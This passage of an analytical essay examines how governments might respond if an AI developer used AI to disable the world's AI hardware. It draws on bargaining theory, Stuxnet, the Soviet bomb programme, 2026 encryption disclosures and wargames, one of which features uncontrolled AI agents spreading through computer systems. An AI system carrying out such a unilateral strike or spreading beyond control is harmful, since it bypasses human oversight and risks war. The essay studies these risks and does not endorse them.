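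Sparing hospitals and power stations would not reassure everyone. A general might conclude that the attacker can single out buildings anywhere in the world and could choose to hit different ones next time.

Participants in the discussion disagreed about what would happen to a small state that hosted the team. One commenter worried that a larger government would seize the AI from Singapore. Another replied that threatening Singapore would look much less attractive if its ally could find and melt arbitrary objects.

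Both could be right at different times. In the first days, the team might depend on one building and a few people who need sleep, and a larger state could seize them by force. Later, the team could have defences nobody could get through. A government that expected this would realise that it had to act before those defences were in place.

### Yielding or striking early

A rival might yield. If nobody can stop the machines, resistance would get people killed and achieve nothing, and the rival might find living without large AI clusters more tolerable than fighting a war it expects to lose. Yudkowsky's remark about a credible threat seems to assume that governments would reason this way.

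A commenter in another LessWrong discussion argued that every government would treat a team that disabled the world's AI hardware as an enemy and destroy it unless it could defend itself, and that countries would then rebuild their chip factories. The team would therefore need an AI able to defeat all the world's armed forces, and would more or less have to become the world's government. Someone replied that the AI could build machines that destroy GPUs, are extremely hard to get rid of, and do little else, but warned that this was not meant to be realistic. Such limited machines might frighten people less, but foreign governments would have to trust somebody's claim about the limits.

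Other writers warn that frightened states may attack. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of papers commissioned by RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. In it, Miles Brundage warns that a state may feel an overwhelming "imperative to strike first" if it believes a rival is close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent. Karl Mueller adds that the belief doesn't have to be true to have this effect, since leaders act on what they think a technology can do. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) raises the possibility that a large gap in AI ability would lead to strikes on a rival's AI infrastructure. After a worldwide attack, only a few sites worth striking might survive, which would make such strikes easier.

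The attack would also remove several reasons for a rival to wait. Before any such attack, Delaney put the chance at about 70% that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. He was not more confident partly because many influential people in China are sceptical that today's kind of AI will get that far, and partly because its establishment might struggle to take such speculation seriously. Both reasons would soon disappear after an AI had shut down most of the world's data centres.

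Delaney's other reasons for Chinese restraint would weaken too. He notes that AI progress has no clear red line, so whoever is ahead can advance gradually without giving rivals an obvious moment to act, but a worldwide attack would give them one. China might also hold back because it expects to catch up quickly, which it could not do without chips. However, it would still fear American retaliation, and its leaders would have just seen evidence that the retaliation could be worse than they had thought.

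Delaney expects a crisis to escalate in steps, starting with cyberattacks and small acts of sabotage, which would give both sides time to negotiate. An attacker who began by disabling all the world's AI hardware would skip those steps. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that the superpowers spent decades developing ways to manage the risk of nuclear war, and that nobody has an equivalent for AI more advanced than people.

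### Promises that nobody could rely on

An attacker who wanted no further conflict would presumably announce that the chips were its only target. Even a sincere announcement might do little to reassure rivals.

James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, explained the general problem in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War is destructive, so both sides would usually prefer some bargain to fighting. They may fight anyway if one side will be much stronger later and cannot credibly promise not to exploit that strength. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Robert Powell argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that large, rapid shifts in power cause a wide range of such conflicts.

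Suppose, for example, that everything the attacker and a rival state care about is worth 100. Of this, 10 is at stake in the next few months, while the attacker is still strengthening its position, and 90 after that. If the rival fights now, it has a 30% chance of winning everything, and each side loses 10 whoever wins. Fighting now is worth 0.3 × 100 − 10 = 20 to the rival and 0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60 to the attacker. Any peaceful split that gave the rival between 20 and 40 would be better for both than fighting.

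If the rival waits, its chance of winning falls to 5%. A war would then be worth 0.05 × 90 − 10 = −5.5 to the rival, so it would never start one, and the attacker would have no reason to concede anything. The attacker can hand over at most the 10 that is at stake now. It can also promise another 15 later, but both sides know that nothing would make it keep that promise. The rival therefore attacks, because attacking now is worth 20 and accepting the offer is worth only 10.

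The result changes if the rival expects to stay as strong as it is today:

| | Rival becomes weak | Rival stays as strong |
|---|---|---|
| Value to the rival of fighting now | 20 | 20 |
| Most the attacker can hand over now | 10 | 10 |
| What the rival could still demand later | 0 | 0.3 × 90 − 10 = 17 |
| Most the attacker can credibly offer | 10 | 27 |
| Rival's better choice | Fight now | Accept an offer above 20 |

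The attacker's intentions are the same in both columns. What differs is whether the rival will be able to enforce the bargain later.

Delaney sees the same difficulty between the United States and China. He finds it hard to imagine anything the United States could say or do before it became dominant that would bind it afterwards, because ordinary international pressure would no longer work. He mentions that the rules governing an AI's behaviour could forbid it from helping to overthrow foreign governments and require it to block attempts to build an AI without this safeguard. He suspects that the United States would be reluctant to restrict itself that much. China would also need some way to check that the AI followed the rules.

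Staying anonymous would protect the attacker from retaliation, but it would also make it harder to reassure others that no further attack was coming. The attacker could promise this in an anonymous message, but nobody could hold it to that promise, inspect its machines or punish it for lying.

The attacker could reassure its rivals more convincingly by destroying its own AI hardware as well, but it would then struggle to enforce its ban or defend itself. If it kept the hardware, even for good reasons, its rivals would find its promises hard to believe.

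### Whether nuclear weapons would still protect a rival

The right-hand column of the table is plausible only if a rival has something the attacker can't take away. For a few states, that would be nuclear weapons.

Delaney thinks that even an early superintelligence might struggle to remove nuclear weapons before their owners noticed and responded. States can keep the systems that control these weapons completely off outside networks. More speculative methods, such as swarms of tiny drones that jam the launch mechanisms with small explosions, would be unlikely to stop every missile. Dozens of warheads might be left, and their owner would probably fire them.

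Fearon argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that a disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores of weapons at about the same time. It would involve thousands of uncertain steps and nobody could rehearse it, so he can't see how even a very advanced AI could reliably estimate its own chance of success. The defender can make the strike harder by using decoys or choosing at random where to put its forces. If missile defences became excellent, a state could smuggle small nuclear devices into the other country in advance.

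Fearon compares conflict between great powers before nuclear weapons to wrestling, where size and strength mostly decide who wins. Between nuclear powers, conflict is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more can hold out against a stronger one. North Korea's economy is tiny compared with the United States', but its nuclear weapons make it quite safe from invasion. By this reasoning, a nuclear state that had lost all its AI chips could still refuse orders from whoever destroyed them.

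The attack itself would weaken Fearon's argument, though. Like a disarming strike, an attack on all the world's AI hardware is a huge, untested operation with thousands of steps that could go wrong. If one had just succeeded, generals would be less reassured by the claim that a disarming strike is too complicated to work. Fearon could reply that a data centre stays in one place and shows up on satellite images, while a submarine does neither. I expect this would persuade some leaders and not others, and according to Mueller, their beliefs would decide what they did.

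Nuclear weapons also deter a private developer less directly. A company has no territory of its own, so a rival could only threaten its host state's. If a rival threatened the United States with nuclear weapons over something a Californian laboratory had done, the US government would have a strong reason to take control of the laboratory.

In his 2024 LessWrong post *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Seth Herd considers an attacker much less capable than the one in Yudkowsky's example. He expects that if AI improves fairly slowly, the first AGI will be unable to build machines that melt GPUs. It would have to hack into rival projects to sabotage them and then monitor the world to stop new ones. He warns that such a weak attempt could fail or escalate to nuclear conflict. He thinks a government would be more likely than a company to try it, but that the risk of nuclear war would also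 be higher.

Weak attempts seem especially dangerous because they would frighten rivals without disarming them. A rival that had lost half its data centres would know somebody was trying to shut down its AI, and would still have its missiles and much of its computing power.

Herd nevertheless came to think that the first groups to control AGI would probably make the attempt. He argues that otherwise more and more people would have AIs that could improve themselves, and whoever told theirs to hide, grow stronger and attack first would probably win. One reader objected that if the first attack wins so easily, a pivotal act can't be very hard. Herd answered that an act can succeed and still be difficult and bloody.

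### Fear that starts before the attack

Rivals might be afraid long before any chips failed. In the discussion of his post *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch argued that people who analyse only the act forget the intentions leading up to it. He wrote that a developer can't build a project designed for such an invasive act without causing trouble along the way, including a lot of fear and panic at other laboratories and institutions.

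The person replying said the plan should be judged by whether aiming for an act by one team reduces the risk of extinction more than aiming for an agreed act by many governments, and that the plan's drawbacks don't settle whether it is a good one. They thought one team was several orders of magnitude more likely to succeed, and that this outweighed everything else, including other people's reactions.

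That estimate seems to assume that the reactions would not stop the team first. Another participant thought that a team would need to be safe from attack before it threatened its competitors. Otherwise, the response could be a missile or police with a search warrant, depending on where the team was.

A known intention would also make it much harder for the team to stay hidden. In the worked example, the probability of a deliberate attack by the leading developer started at 10% and rose to about 37%. If investigators had heard the developer's staff discuss a pivotal act, and so started at 20% with the other explanations scaled down to match, the same evidence would raise the probability to about 57%.

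Even abstract public discussion of the idea could have some of this effect. A foreign intelligence service that reads LessWrong knows that people close to the AI industry have talked for years about a strike on everyone else's chips. It might discount Yudkowsky's assurance that he had no plan to carry out his example.

### Whether using an ability spends it

Rivals would be less afraid if the attack could work only once. Unlike a bomber, which is still useful after the enemy has seen it, a secret way into a computer may stop working as soon as somebody finds it.

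In *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020), Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long studied how states decide whether to reveal secret military abilities. Revealing one can deter or intimidate a rival, but the rival may then find a way to counter it. They expect states to be readier to reveal an ability that they could replace or that the rival could do little to counter.

During the Cold War, the United States lost an ability because it was exposed. Canopy Wing, a secret American project in the 1980s, aimed to interfere with Soviet nuclear command. An American soldier sold documents about it to East German intelligence, and the Soviets reportedly worked out countermeasures.

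Lewis (2012), in *In Defense of Stuxnet*, rejected the idea that the Stuxnet worm had released a new force into the world, as Hiroshima had. He wrote that perhaps forty states had military cyber programmes or were acquiring them, and that perhaps five (the United States, Britain, Israel, Russia and China) could already use software to wreck industrial machinery. An experiment at the Idaho National Laboratory had shown years earlier that such an attack was possible.

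Lewis also thought that most cyberattacks work only once, because software makers fix the flaws an attack exposes. Stuxnet would not work if somebody launched it again. He noted that it had infected many computers around the world but damaged machinery at only one site. States that could make something similar had refrained from attacking the United States because they expected a violent response, and he thought the discovery of Stuxnet had not changed that calculation.

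Iran's later behaviour counts somewhat against him. In August 2012 the Shamoon virus wiped about 30,000 computers at the Saudi oil company Aramco. In a 2013 document later published by The Intercept, the NSA blamed Iran, whose own oil industry had suffered a similar attack in April 2012, and wrote that Iran had shown "a clear ability to learn from the capabilities and actions of others". Iran does seem to have learned from being a victim, though it was apparently copying the attack on its oil industry rather than Stuxnet.

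Lewis argued that Stuxnet revealed little because several states could already do much the same. That argument would not apply well to a strike on AI hardware. If investigators concluded that only one or two actors could have disabled the world's chips, the attack would reveal a great deal about the attacker. If anyone with a good open-weight model could have done it, governments would learn less about the attacker and perhaps more about how vulnerable they all were.

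The single-use argument also needs changing if an AI found the flaws. Owners could fix every flaw the attack exposed, but the attacker would still have the model that found them. The owners would have to find the remaining flaws before the attacker did, with most of the world's AI hardware out of action. On Green and Long's reasoning, the attacker would have little to lose by revealing this ability to find flaws, because its rivals would be too weakened to counter it.

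### What the Soviet Union did after Hiroshima

Lewis was right that Stuxnet was no Hiroshima. But when the United States showed at Hiroshima that it had a weapon the Soviet Union lacked, the Soviet Union neither gave in nor attacked.

Stalin already knew about the American bomb. His spies had reported on it for years, and President Truman told him at Potsdam in July 1945 that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force. The Soviet bomb project had begun during the war but was small. David Holloway writes in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that its scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, had roughly a hundred scientists at the end of 1944.

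On August 20, 1945, two weeks after the United States bombed Hiroshima, Stalin put a new committee in charge of the Soviet atomic bomb project. Lavrenty Beria, his security chief, headed it, and it could take whatever people and materials it needed. By one account in Holloway's book, Stalin told the project's leaders that Hiroshima had shaken the whole world and destroyed the balance of power, and that he wanted a bomb in the shortest possible time. In January 1946 he told Kurchatov not to look for cheap methods and to work on a Russian scale. The first Soviet test came four years after Hiroshima.

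The use of the atomic bomb changed Stalin's priorities much more than his knowledge. A strike on AI hardware might do the same to governments today. They have all heard that advanced AI could be dangerous, but they might give that danger higher priority after seeing AI disable their data centres.

The Soviet Union did not become noticeably more cooperative either. At a foreign ministers' meeting in London that September, Vyacheslav Molotov conceded little and joked about whether his American counterpart had an atomic bomb in his pocket. Holloway argues that Soviet leaders thought it important to show the bomb did not intimidate them.

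This is one case, and the Soviet Union had advantages that the victims of a strike on AI hardware might lack. Its army was in the middle of Europe, and the United States had very few bombs. More importantly, nothing prevented the Soviet Union from building its own reactors. A state that had lost its AI chips, and expected to lose their replacements too, could not respond with a similar crash programme. Without that option, a frightened government would be closer to having to choose between yielding and fighting. It might also invest in weapons that don't depend on AI chips.

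The United States had the only atomic bombs for four years and never used them to stop the Soviet programme, although some Americans proposed it. Those who can disarm a rival, or think they might be able to, won't necessarily try. A team that had already disabled the world's AI hardware could not claim such restraint.

### An ability announced, with its methods withheld

The cryptography findings of late 2026 were a much milder display of a new ability than an attack on the world's AI hardware would be. Those who had the ability warned people about it and did not use it on anyone, but outsiders still struggled to judge how worried to be.

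On November 30, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on some of the encryption meant to replace today's. Two days later, three US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). The agencies wrote that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA, one of the three, separately urged the operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer encryption.

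The NSA also published guidance telling operators to find and remove several encryption methods, including some widely used for websites, software and cryptocurrencies. It did not say anyone had broken them. Nobody outside the agencies could tell whether they meant Monday's research or something worse. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), the NSA called the discoveries a significant threat to systems protecting sensitive information in a separate notice, and Reuters could not immediately reconcile this with the joint statement.

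Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told journalists on December 3 that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in use today, but he would not name them. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that the NCSC had learned of the discovery from the Americans through classified channels. According to The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026), the prime minister's office agreed with the NSA that there might be a serious risk, but not an imminent or widespread one.

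Whitehouse also said that he did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery, which would remain "the domain of national security". He was judging who would be capable of an attack before one had happened. If somebody exploited the weaknesses next month, British officials would presumably first suspect states and the companies that found them.

Investors had less information. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes cryptocurrencies plunging and cybersecurity shares soaring during the week, amid rumours that AI was about to solve P versus NP, a mathematical problem with large implications for encryption. On Saturday, December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI issued the joint statement naming themselves as the discoverers. They explained that the weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics and had always existed, and that the newest encryption standards did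 not have them.

The statement calmed investors only briefly. According to The Rupture Brief, bitcoin rose about 3%, from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700, but had lost the gain by mid-afternoon. Bitcoin's price moves a lot for many reasons, so this is weak evidence of how investors took the statement. But the companies had not said whether the type of mathematics behind the signatures that authorise bitcoin payments was affected, so holders still did not know whether their bitcoin was secure.

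The companies had good reasons not to name the algorithm, since naming it would have told every hostile intelligence service where to look. But because they withheld it, outsiders could not check how far the ability went. An attacker who wanted to convince the world that it could disable chips and nothing else would face a worse version of this problem, because showing exactly how the attack worked would help people defend against the next one.

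Much of the official reassurance also relied on good relations between the companies and the government. An American official told Caputo and colleagues that bank accounts were not being drained and nobody needed to hoard food. The official added that terrible scenarios were even less likely as long as the government and the private sector worked together. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, also stressed cooperation. A company that had disabled everyone's data centres without permission could not offer that reassurance, and its government could do so only by admitting it was involved.

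Revealing the ability prompted people to defend against it, as Green and Long would expect. Anthropic and OpenAI sped up their own change of encryption and tightened security around their most capable models. The NCSC kept its existing deadline of 2030 for the most important systems, though Whitehouse said nobody should treat the deadline as optional any longer. Owners of AI hardware would get no such warning before a surprise attack.

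### Crises played out as games

Nobody has lived through a crisis like this, so researchers have asked people to play through similar ones. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), by Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer, describes the largest relevant exercise, which is about nuclear command. In the exercise, teams drawn from 580 players acted as the leaders of an imaginary state in a crisis with a nuclear-armed rival.

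The researchers told some teams that they had a secret way to hack the rival's nuclear command system, and told some that their own system might be vulnerable to hacking. Each team was told one of these things, both or neither, which produced four versions of the same crisis.

The teams with a weakness were not the quickest to use nuclear weapons, which is not what we would expect if frightened states tend to strike early. Schneider and colleagues found that fear and uncertainty about a team's own vulnerability created no immediate incentive to launch first. The researchers were more worried about the teams that had the secret weapon, which became overconfident and attacked the rival's nuclear forces more aggressively. Vulnerable teams tended to give launch authority to lower-ranking commanders in advance, or to automate part of the decision, so that a hacker could not cut off their weapons.

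This suggests that a rival might not panic when it first learns of a strike on AI hardware, which is mildly good news. But it might quietly loosen its control over its nuclear weapons, making an accidental launch more likely for as long as the fear lasted. The finding about overconfidence applies to the attacker, which might overestimate what else it could get away with after such a large success.

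*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour RAND exercise. Exercises of this type take ten to sixteen participants. The players acted as senior American officials advising the president. In the first turn, they faced a massive cyberattack, and the government could not work out who was behind it. In the second, set about a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents with no known motive were responsible and were spreading through computer systems around the world.

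The players favoured very different responses depending on whether they suspected China, terrorists or a rogue AI, and Smith and colleagues call these responses mutually incompatible. A threat that might restrain China would have no effect on an AI that ignores threats, and bombing China would make it hard to secure Chinese cooperation against a rogue AI. The players therefore put great weight on identifying the attacker quickly.

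Players also doubted that the government could analyse the attack alone. Many noted that AI expertise is concentrated in private companies, so officials might need help from the AI laboratories. Players asked for backup systems for critical infrastructure and a response plan written before the crisis, but thought the United States had not done the work to produce such a plan.

Games like these are better for finding out what people would argue about than for predicting what they would do. RAND's researchers say they use such games when nobody yet understands which factors matter, and that they would need to run a scenario many more times before judging which policies are best. The researchers also chose the culprit themselves and told the players who it was after a week, whereas a real government might never find out.

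Schneider and colleagues can compare their four conditions, so their results are stronger evidence of what difference a weapon or a weakness makes. But their players knew that nobody would die, and had not spent years in office growing suspicious of a particular rival. They had also only been told that they might have a weakness, whereas a government whose data centres had just been disabled would already have seen what its enemy could do.
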